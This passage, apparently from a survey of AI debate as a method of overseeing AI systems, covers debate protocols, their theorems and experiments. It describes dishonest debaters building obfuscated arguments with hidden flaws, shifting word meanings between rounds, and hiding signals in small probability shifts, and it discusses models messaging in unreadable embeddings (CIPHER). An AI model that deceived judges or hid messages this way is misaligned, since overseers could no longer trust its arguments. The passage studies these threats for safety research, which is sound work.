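2. The debaters produce a random number between 0 and 1 together. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a number, and they add the two and drop any whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can steer it alone.
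3. The proposer records a yes if the random number is no larger than the stated probability, and a no otherwise.
4. The critic either lets the debate go on to the next step or stops it and disputes the stated probability.

If the critic stops the debate, the judge asks many people the disputed question and compares the share who say yes with the stated probability. The proposer loses if the gap reaches a fixed tolerance, and wins otherwise. If the critic never stops the debate, the answer recorded at the last step decides the outcome.

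Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to combine all the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The proposer leaves out one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find such a flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters check only that study, and the proposer wins if close to three quarters of them find the flaw. The proposer can also plan the whole analysis itself, as long as it justifies the plan in steps that people could check.

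The protocol also needs a condition on the procedure, because errors too small for the judge to notice could add up over many steps. Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 questions and ends in "yes" only if every answer is yes. If each question has a 99.8 per cent chance of a yes, the procedure ends in "yes" only 14 per cent of the time, but a proposer who states 100 per cent at every step makes a final "yes" look certain. To have a 95 per cent chance of hearing even one no to a disputed question, the judge would have to put it to roughly 1,500 people, which is more work than answering all 1,000 questions once.

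Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz. If nobody's probability of answering yes to any question changes by more than ε, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than *K* × ε. In the example, a change of 0.002 per question raises the final probability from 0.14 to 1, so *K* is at least 430. Another procedure might put one question to 1,000 people, each with a 75 per cent chance of saying yes, and follow the majority. Each person's chance has to drop by nearly 25 percentage points before the outcome is in much doubt, so *K* is below 4. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with *K*² and does not depend on *T*, so the protocol saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

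Under this condition, an honest proposer wins with probability at least 3/5 if the claim is true, and a dishonest proposer wins against an honest critic with probability at most 2/5 if the claim is false. Being 99 per cent sure of the right verdict would take a majority vote over about 130 debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a slightly different version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step.

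The published constants are far too large for practical use. Even if *K* is 1, the tolerance is 1/600, and the judge needs about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. This number is called "constant" only because it doesn't grow with the length of the task. A usable version would have to use far fewer answers and provide a weaker guarantee.

### What the theorems guarantee

In doubly-efficient debate, the correct verdict is the one the written procedure would produce if people answered all of its small questions. The 3/5 and 2/5 bounds refer to that verdict and hold only if the debater it favours plays honestly. The PSPACE theorem likewise holds only if the debaters play optimally and the judge makes no mistakes.

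The guarantee doesn't cover whether people's answers are true. If most raters overlook a flaw in one of the caffeine studies, honest play keeps that study in the analysis. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow answers to vary at random around what people in general would say, but they leave open what happens when the answers are wrong on some questions. The researcher's plan could also be bad, even if every step follows it. The theorem shows that honest play gives better odds to whichever debater has the truth on its side, but it doesn't show that training will lead to honest play.

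Holland and colleagues add that a correct verdict doesn't control what else the judge takes away from a debate. In their example, a proposer can establish that a bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. In the protocol above, a proposer can shift each stated probability slightly up or down to signal something unrelated to the question. Small enough shifts hardly affect its chance of winning, but over many rounds they can reveal a good deal. Holland and colleagues suggest letting the critic also object to a small bias that persists over many rounds, though the judge then has to check more than one step.

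### How little the judge has to read

The 2023 theorem limits how many answers the judge needs from people. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the bits the judge has to read. A problem's Debate Query Complexity is the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict when one debater plays perfectly.

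A computation can be described as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The proposer writes down the value of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the critic's message, the value of that gate and its two inputs. Naming one of *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits, so the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits. That is 13 bits for a circuit with 1,024 gates and 23 for one with a million.

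The critic can check the judge's work in the same way. If the judge would have to run a long program to evaluate a debate, the proposer can write down each step of that program, and the critic can point to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) use this to prove that essentially everything a polynomial-time judge can decide by debate can also be decided by a judge who reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The exact class of problems is PSPACE/poly, because they allow the judge some fixed extra information for each question length.

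The judge can't do much better than this. Someone who reads *q* bits one at a time, choosing each based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^*q* different positions. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge reads "around 20" bits for a question of this length, however complex the problem is, but that is closer to a minimum. Their own formula gives 43 if evaluating the debate takes a circuit with a trillion gates.

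A judge who picks positions at random can decide from even less of the transcript. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that such a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. That number excludes bits read from the question itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) include those bits and prove that if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, such a judge must read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits, even if allowed to err up to a third of the time. For a question of a million bits, that minimum is about 17 bits.

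Bits are a poor measure of human effort, so twenty bits may take a person much longer than a few seconds. An expert may need an afternoon to decide whether a study has a clear flaw, even though the answer is only one bit. The 2026 results also return to the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list tests with real language models among the open problems.

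### Doing without the critic

A single prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of any claim in PSPACE, as Adi Shamir proved in 1992. The second debater matters when some steps depend on human judgement, because Shamir's proof needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. His proof fails when part of the computation is a black box, but the debate theorem still holds. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can work for every computation with a black box. The result may depend on every answer the black box gives, and the verifier would then have to check them all. In a sum of 1,024 numbers, for example, one false entry changes the total, and a random look-up has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

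Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the answers are wrong. If a dishonest prover has to falsify more than a tenth of the answers to change the result, 44 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false answer. Chen and colleagues argue that anything based on human judgement should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes, and that asking several people each question can help make it so.

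Zhang and colleagues set out when one person's exchange with one model counts as an interactive proof. They need an upper limit *q* on the chance that a false claim passes a check, whatever the model writes, and a lower limit *c* on the chance that the person carries out the check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of these limits falls to a chosen error level, such as 5 per cent, which is then the most likely any given false claim is to be accepted. The person accepts a true claim with at least the probability that, in every round, the model answers adequately and the person makes no mistake. The exchange is an interactive proof if the person's part could be written as a polynomial-time procedure and the person is sufficiently more likely to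 accept a true claim than a false one.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to a claimed product of two matrices. If a person multiplies the matrices by hand and gets this right 93.8 per cent of the time, they will accept a false product at most 6.2 per cent of the time. Five quick random tests lower that limit to 3.3 per cent, even though a false product can pass each correctly performed test up to half the time. Under the same assumptions, the person accepts a true product at least 91 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues assumed these human error rates and did not measure them.

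Random checks work much less well when a claim can fail in just one place. If the conference schedule from the earlier example breaks one of its 50 requirements, the organiser needs 149 random draws to bring the risk of missing the conflict below 5 per cent, even if every check is accurate. Checking all 50 would be quicker. If a critic knows where the conflict is and points to it, the organiser needs only one check.

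## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A critic can point the judge to a mistake only if it knows where the mistake is. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI began testing debate with people in place of models. Debaters who understood physics well argued about questions from the book *Thinking Physics* before judges who knew much less. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, rather than one detectable only by statistical comparison with a baseline.

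The first debates, in free text, didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or answered with other questions. The researchers therefore split the debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their positions with a few short claims and objected to each other's, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. The judge decided the debate based on its last round. Dishonest debaters then shifted the meaning of vague phrases between rounds, so the researchers added cross-examination.

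Dishonest debaters could also stall by repeatedly returning to the same question, so a debater lost a small part of its score each time it chose where the debate went next. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that an honest debater who knows where the opponent went wrong recovers those points by winning. A dishonest debater keeps losing points without finding a mistake, because the honest argument doesn't contain one.

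All of this helps only if the honest debater can find the mistake. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that dishonest debaters could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, which it called the obfuscated arguments problem. Inattentive judges were not the cause, since the researchers by then accepted only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong.

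To build such an argument, the debater picks a claim related to its answer that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both statements in the same way. After many repetitions, either the debater happens to be defending something true, or it has collected so many false assumptions that it can easily support a false answer. It doesn't know which of its steps are false, so an opponent with the same knowledge can't tell either.

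### A false conclusion from steps that are almost all true

Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic that allows exact calculation. A debater wants to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

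The debater then supports each of these claims with two more, using new statements B and C that also have an even chance of being true. With an arrow for "if ... then", the four supporting claims are:

| Claim | False only when | Chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| B → A | A is false and B is true | 1/4 |
| (B → A) → A | A is false and B is false | 1/4 |
| C → (A → F) | A is true and C is true | 1/4 |
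| (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) | A is true and C is false | 1/4 |

The first two claims together imply A, and the last two imply "if A, then F", so all four together imply F. Exactly one of the four is false. Each further level doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false. After ten levels, F is still false, but the 1,024 claims that together imply it each have a 99.9 per cent chance of being true.

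We can infer very little about the conclusion from the 99.9 per cent figure, because the chance that every claim is true depends on how the errors are linked. If each of the 1,024 claims had an independent 1 in 1,024 chance of being false, all of them would be true about 37 per cent of the time. This argument always contains exactly one false claim, while an honest argument of the same length contains none. In all three cases, a judge who checks a handful of claims will most likely find them all correct. A critic who has to guess at every split reaches the false claim in one debate out of 1,024.

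### Why the judge can't just reject such arguments

An honest critic can say that one of an argument's steps must be wrong without knowing which, but a dishonest critic can say the same about an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes. The honest debater shows that the number isn't prime by running a quick test and proving that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, choosing X so that the factors seem equally likely to lie on either side. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably identifying which one would amount to being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater replies that the proof that the test is reliable also contains a mistake somewhere.

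Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in its proof, if there is one, is far easier than factoring the number. They found no such difference in the physics debates. In dishonest arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, there was no early sign of which half contained the mistake. Honest arguments were long too. Two that the researchers had written out less than halfway already had around 30 steps each, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

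Barnes told Filan that the researchers had not robustly shown this problem by experiment. They had constructed a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a practised debater could produce them at will. This makes the problem plausible but doesn't show how often it happens.

Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out every step in advance, as in doubly-efficient debate, so that the critic can read them all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why that may take too many steps. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, and each shortcut takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. If the debaters write out only the 1,000 shortcuts and explain one disputed shortcut, they need 2,000 steps. But the critic has to know which shortcut to dispute, and the proposer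 can choose shortcuts that neither of them can assess.

The same post suggests letting the critic test whether the proposer could know what it claims to know. In the factoring case, the critic could multiply two large primes and ask the proposer to factor the product. If the proposer fails, it isn't justified in claiming to know where the factors of a similar number don't lie. According to the post, this test works for some kinds of problems but not others.

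### Letting the critic be unsure

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) have the critic, now called the estimator, only estimate how likely each claim is to be true, so it no longer has to find the mistake. The proposer, called the prover, chooses which claim to debate next. The first version of the theory defined its main condition wrongly, and three researchers who then joined the project found and fixed the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected theory.

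A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the original claim is true, and the estimator states a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator states probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
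5. When the claims are small enough, a person judges the last one.

The prover scores by correctly saying whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. In the middle of a debate, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the one implied by its estimates for the sub-claims. At the end, it compares the estimator's final probability with the person's judgement. Each round counts for more than the one before.

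Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims that must all be true, and exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. The estimator says that the main claim is false, that one of the ten sub-claims is false, and that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. The prover now picks a sub-claim, says that 90 per cent is too low, and a person judges it. Nine times out of ten the sub-claim is true and the prover gains 0.1. Otherwise it loses 0.9. On average it gains

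(0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0

The prover does no better with the answer "too high". It can gain only if it can locate the flaw more accurately than the estimator can, and in an obfuscated argument it can't.

However, the estimator can give the same answers when all ten sub-claims are true. It is then completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on each sub-claim, so the honest prover has no large error to point to. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs an argument in which small errors can't add up to a large one. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, however the errors are linked. In the example, ten errors of 10 per cent can overturn the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 10.

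Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness for stable arguments. If the prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable at every step, its expected score over *d* rounds is at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), whatever the estimator does. They also prove a form of protocol soundness: for any prover strategy, some estimator can hold the prover's average score to little more than 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that lies on a fifth of the questions can therefore be held to about four fifths of the score that an honest prover with stable arguments is guaranteed.

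The soundness result doesn't depend on stability. An obfuscated argument for a false claim loses on average, but so does an unstable argument for a true claim, even if both debaters know the claim is true. The protocol doesn't solve the problem that troubled Barnes and Christiano, which was how to tell the two apart. It rejects both, which is safer than accepting both but means that some true answers can't win.

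### What an average guarantee leaves open

The proof shows that a good estimator exists that needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, but it gives no practical way to find one. The procedure that constructs the estimator repeatedly compares its probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has. The estimate of computing power also assumes only a few sub-claims at a time, because the bound on the estimator's size grows roughly eightfold with each additional sub-claim, or about a billionfold for ten.

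The right estimator also depends on the prover. The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (here, the prover) commits to a strategy and a follower (the estimator) chooses the best reply. An estimator that defeats one dishonest strategy may do badly against another, so it has to adapt each time the prover changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times during training for every update of the prover.

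If training reaches such an equilibrium, and stable arguments exist for nearly all questions, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of them correctly, where ε is a small number that depends on how well the conditions hold. If ε is 0.002, that is over 99 per cent. An insurer with 10,000 claims could then expect fewer than 100 wrong answers. But all of those could concern slow leaks, because the theorem limits only the overall error rate.

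### Checking a random piece of evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for each individual claim. Its protocol is simpler and works for the same stable arguments. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the critic shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of these answers, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one. A person judges the sub-claim reached in the last round.

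One example is a claim that counts as true if most papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the proposer says that 66 of them meet this condition. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proposer has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A critic who doesn't know which ones are misdescribed can pick one of the 66 at random and will find a misdescribed paper with probability at least 17/66, or just over 1/4.

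Now suppose the proposer says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single false description could turn a minority into a majority, and checking one of the 50 at random would find it only one time in 50. The critic can object that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer then loses even if 50 papers really do support the claim.

Li and colleagues define how much sensitivity is too much using fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all the answers would change the conclusion. Each sub-claim is given a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total of all the weights, and it is the ρ in the stability condition.

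With 66 supporting papers, reversing any 17 changes the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17. The total weight, ρ, is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, reversing any one changes the majority, so each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. For ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10.

The critic also uses the weights to choose which sub-claim to examine, picking each with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Suppose the claim in the first example also requires that a certain data set is genuine. Reversing that one answer changes the conclusion, so it gets a weight of 1, and the total rises to about 4.9. The critic then examines the data set about 20 per cent of the time and each supporting paper about 1.2 per cent of the time. If the proposer's conclusion is false, the false answers form a sensitive block with a total weight of at least 1, so the critic picks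 one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

### The cost of three levels

Suppose the proposer supports each sub-claim with 99 more in the same way, down to a third level. If ρ is 4, the critic has at least a 1/4 chance of following the lie at each level, so one run of the debate catches it with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. With 191 runs, each taking one human judgement, the debate catches a false claim at least once with 95 per cent probability. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement in total, but somebody would have to write out and read all 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom of the full argument.

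The number of runs needed to catch a lie still multiplies by about four with every level. At ten levels, a single run would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of catching one. The method takes much less work than checking everything, but the argument has to stay fairly shallow.

In return, Li and colleagues get a stronger guarantee. An honest proposer with a stable argument wins every run, and a proposer making a false claim loses a run with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever it does. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice regardless of how the other plays. The critic doesn't have to adapt to a particular opponent, which should make training easier.

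This assumes that the person judging the bottom-level claims never makes a mistake. If people wrongly rejected 1 per cent of true bottom-level claims, an honest proposer would lose at least one of 191 runs about 85 per cent of the time. The overseer would then have to count losses instead of rejecting the claim after the first loss. At that error rate, an honest proposer would lose about two runs on average and a dishonest one might lose as few as three, so telling them apart would take many more runs.

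Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument. Suppose a critic and a judge cooperate, can see the whole argument, and ask people *m* questions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is always a false version of the argument that they can distinguish from the true one with an advantage of at most *m*/ρ^*d*. To be right 95 per cent of the time on both versions, they need at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* answers, which is 58 in the three-level example. The protocol's 191 is of the same order. If ρ were 50 at every level, they would need at least 112,500.

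The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn the answer to a question is to ask it. It also requires all the questions at the bottom to be different. The count includes questions the critic answers by predicting what people would say, so the proof also covers doubly-efficient debate, which uses only one human judgement. If one answer carried information about others, a better protocol might exist. The strongest known proof methods would require reading human judgement like a computer program, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They leave open whether some weaker kind of structure would be enough.

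### An attempt to train it

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate. Most of the work used a very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, for both roles. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. After every batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the commercial models' verdicts. After every fifth batch, they trained the prover by rewarding it for its results in the debates.

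Neither model learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's errors fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou describe this as a collapse into strategies that exploit the estimator or convey nothing, but their own measurements show that the prover hardly changed from its starting point. It seems not to have learned the game at all, let alone how to exploit it. Somewhat longer runs with models of three and eight billion parameters went no better. In a transcript from the three-billion model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50 per cent even though it was given the passage.

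The experiment shows that small models can't yet split a claim into sensible parts or judge those parts, and any debate protocol would fail under those conditions. It provides little evidence about larger models. It also doesn't test the protocol's defence against obfuscated arguments, because the debates were shallow and Guan and Hou did not plant any hidden flaws. They argue that small scale doesn't fully explain the failure, but they also list model size and computing power among the study's limitations.

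Their account of earlier research is unreliable. They list the wrong co-authors for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and they describe the 2018 theorem as being about debaters limited to polynomial time, when it is about debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Which questions have stable arguments

A stable argument still holds if it loses some of its support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect to find such arguments in empirical science and law, where a conclusion often rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They also give the example of a programmer who writes enough tests for a piece of code that no single test matters much. The support must have a margin, so agreement among 66 of 99 studies would make an argument stable, but a bare majority of 50 would not.

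A mathematical proof is unstable as it stands, because one false step ruins it. Long calculations have the same weakness. When the debaters halve a sum of 1,024 numbers ten times, both halves have to be right each time, so ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels, which multiplies to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Random choices would save nothing over checking every number. A contract in which every clause has to be free of loopholes is also unstable, as is a program that one security hole would compromise. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest formal proofs, which a computer can check in full.

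Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural because nobody should trust an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy human judgements. That is reasonable advice about what to believe, but the unstable questions still exist. Barnes and Christiano expect many important decisions to have no supporting argument short enough or robust enough to check this way. Their physics questions seem to be of this kind, since an error in any one of many steps could undermine the honest arguments. Nobody has measured how common such questions are among those that people would want to put to a debate.

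A debater can sometimes make an argument stable by changing the claim it supports. The claim "most papers report that the drug works" has a stable argument if the majority is large. Concluding that the drug works also requires the published papers to be a fair sample of the research, and the whole conclusion depends on that single claim. If companies left their failed trials unpublished, the debate could confirm the count of papers correctly and still support the false conclusion that the drug works.

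Some knowledge may not break down into steps. Barnes pointed out to Filan that a model may rely on a rule of thumb only because it worked well throughout training. In principle, the proposer could state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data, and the critic could challenge one of the figures. But neither debater would have these figures, because an efficient learner keeps the rule and discards the record of where it worked.

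## Natural language as the carrier of the argument

In most of these protocols, the debaters write ordinary sentences, and the judge's last small check is usually about a sentence too. Irving and colleagues asked a human judge to decide which debater gave the most true and useful information, which a person can do only if they can read the debaters' statements.

Ordinary language can also express questions that nobody knows how to state formally. No equation defines a "clear methodological flaw", but a researcher can read a claim that a study has one, check the study and disagree. However, sentences are much less exact than the running totals and circuit gates in the theorems.

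### Debate without words

Some researchers have tried having models debate without words. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every word-piece in its vocabulary, picking one, and moving on to the next position. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Let Models Speak Ciphers* that picking one discards information about the others. In one of their examples, a model wrote a 9 where the right digit was 6, and the text did not show the other model that 6 had been a serious candidate.

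In their method, CIPHER, the models skip the picking and send each other averages. A model represents each word-piece as a list of numbers, called its embedding. At each position, the sender computes

message = sum over all word-pieces *w* of (probability of *w*) × (embedding of *w*)

and the receiver takes this in as if it were the embedding of a real word. If the sender gives "9" a probability of 55 per cent and "6" a probability of 45, the message lies between the two.

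Pham and colleagues tested this in peer debates, mostly between two copies of a model over three rounds. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from 2023, got 85.0 per cent of six-number arithmetic problems right with CIPHER, 81.1 with written debate and 79.7 with a vote among five answers. On 200 grade-school word problems, the figures were 66.0, 64.8 and 64.3, so CIPHER led written debate by two or three questions. Across all the models and tasks tested, CIPHER's gain over written debate was between 0.5 and 5 percentage points. These models were far weaker than today's, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

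Pham and colleagues point out that people can still read the messages by replacing each average with the nearest real word, but this discards the information that made the method work. In the example above, the nearest word would probably be "9", and the reader would lose the 45 per cent on "6". Pham and colleagues kept nearly all of the benefit when they used averages only at positions where the model was unsure, but accuracy fell sharply when they used them only where it was confident.

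"Let Models Speak Ciphers" argues that people don't necessarily need to understand what the models tell each other. That is reasonable in peer debate if the only goal is a better final answer. In a judged debate, the judge has to follow the exchange, and a human judge can't compare the lists of numbers that CIPHER's debaters exchange with a sentence in a contract. Even a language model judge would have to share the debaters' vocabulary, because CIPHER works only between models that split text into the same word-pieces.

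### What the theorems need from a sentence

The sum of 1,024 numbers is easy to debate because each claimed total is either true or false and addition determines how the parts combine. Ordinary sentences often have no fixed truth value and no comparable rule for combining them.

In Zhang and colleagues' model of a person questioning an AI system, each statement must be definitely true or false and must stay the same throughout the review. In their conference example, "the schedule has no conflicts" means that every session fits the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and that no two overlapping sessions share a speaker or a room. The organiser writes out all the requirements before questioning the model, so its answers can't change what the organiser checks. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the schedule has a conflict regardless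 of the model's answers.

Few questions come with precise definitions. In their later rules, Barnes and Christiano asked judges which of two answers was better instead of whether an answer was true, because truth can depend on definitions. This lets a judge choose between two imperfect answers, but it doesn't give the debaters a rule for combining sub-claims, and "better" can also be vague.

### A word that changes meaning between rounds

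In their February 2020 write-up, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a vague word can defeat the halving game. There are four primes up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater claims that there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first part, or 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. Each part is true if "between" includes both ends, but then the two parts count 5 twice.

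Here the opponent can simply point out the double counting. Doing this was much harder in the physics debates, where debaters had about 250 characters to refer to a concept the judge had never encountered. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that the tub would overflow when the air escaped, because "the iceberg's displacement" would increase. The phrase could mean the water displaced by the ice alone or by the ice and air together, and the debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. The ice alone does displace more water, because it sinks lower, but the tub overflows only if the ice and air together displace more than before, and they don't.

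An honest debater limited to 250 characters will also use some vague phrases, so the judge can't rule against a debater simply for using one. Barnes and colleagues therefore let each debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, which has not seen anything that happened since. In the prime number debate, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using only <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits, so the claim that there are two such primes is false. If the copy includes both 5 and 10, the honest debater attacks the addition instead. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

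Cross-examination also extends what debate can settle in theory. If the halving game concerns a computation whose memory is too large for the judge to read, the proposer can describe the halfway state only loosely. Many states would fit that description, and the proposer can decide later which one it meant. With cross-examination, the critic asks separate copies of the proposer about single bits of the memory. The copies can't adjust their answers to the later debate, so the proposer is in effect committed to one state without anyone writing it all out. Barnes and colleagues show that this expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems where even checking a "yes" may take exponentially many steps.

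The proof relies on the critic knowing how the copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by assuming that the debaters are copies of one another and know the same things. Human debaters don't all know the same things and can't be copied. In one version of the rules for people, a debater who was surprised by an answer could rewind the debate to the relevant round and have the opponent commit to a definition. This version depended on debaters acting in good faith, since a losing debater could keep rewinding. Another version used teams of two, with one partner waiting outside the room to answer questions without having heard the debate, but Barnes and colleagues had not tried it when they wrote.

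They reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but gave no figures for how much it improved judges' accuracy. The examples involved phrases that one question could clear up. For phrases that need many questions, they gave what they called a hand-wavy argument that a debater has to commit to specific claims to argue for anything. A debater who calls a question badly framed and refuses to say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later, because the opponent can quote the refusal.

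Barnes and colleagues also worried that training with cross-examination might never settle down. A dishonest debater does best when its answers match those of its own copies but remain unpredictable to its opponent, like a team trying to coordinate its moves in rock-paper-scissors. They thought that such a game has no equilibrium. Cross-examination also doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because the dishonest debater can't locate the flaw either.

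### A premise that nobody stated

Suppose Lee's keynote ends at 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:30 in a building across town. Zhang and colleagues' definition allows back-to-back sessions, so the schedule passes every check on the organiser's list, and "no conflicts" is true by that definition. If the organiser then concludes that everyone can attend their assigned sessions, no word has changed its meaning, but the conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that getting from one room to another takes no time.

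In the protocols where the proposer writes out every step, the critic wins by naming a line that doesn't follow from earlier ones. The list of requirements contains no false line, so the critic has to think of travel time and object that the list omits it. A judge who has run a conference might think of it too, but debate is meant for subjects where the judge lacks this kind of knowledge.

Requiring debaters to state every premise wouldn't work either. Hardly any argument in ordinary language is valid exactly as written, so a dishonest critic could keep asking about unstated premises, such as whether the clocks in the two buildings agree, whether Lee is well enough to attend and whether the doors will be unlocked. An honest proposer would run out of space before answering every question. The judge therefore has to decide which missing premises matter, using general knowledge of the world.

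### A breakdown that the judge has to read

Even when every sub-claim is clear and true, the debaters may disagree about what the sub-claims show together. In a hypothetical debate about whether a city's new bus lane is a success, the proposer breaks the question into two claims, that buses now run faster and that most bus passengers are satisfied. The critic accepts both but objects that the lane has slowed ambulances. No rule like addition determines whether the first two claims are enough to show that the lane is a success.

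Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters exploit this in their early physics debates. A debater would break the problem down wrongly, then fill in the parts with individually true claims. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack such a framework than when they could build their own case. The February 2020 rules therefore had both debaters present their arguments at the same time and let them object to an argument's structure as well as its parts. Under Barnes and Christiano's later rules, debaters could also argue about which answer was better given everything established in that round.

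These rules let the critic say that the breakdown is wrong, but the judge still has to decide whether it is. In the bus lane debate, the disputed claim becomes "if buses run faster and passengers are satisfied, the lane is a success". This claim is about as hard to settle as the original question, because it contains the whole disagreement over what counts as success. The judge can no longer settle the debate with a small check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a dishonest debater can also split an easy question into sub-claims that are too hard for anyone to settle.

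There is some evidence that people judge isolated steps poorly. In a 2020 experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges identified some of the invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Smaller checks aren't always easier, because a sentence taken out of its argument loses some of the context that gives it a definite meaning.

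### True statements chosen for their effect

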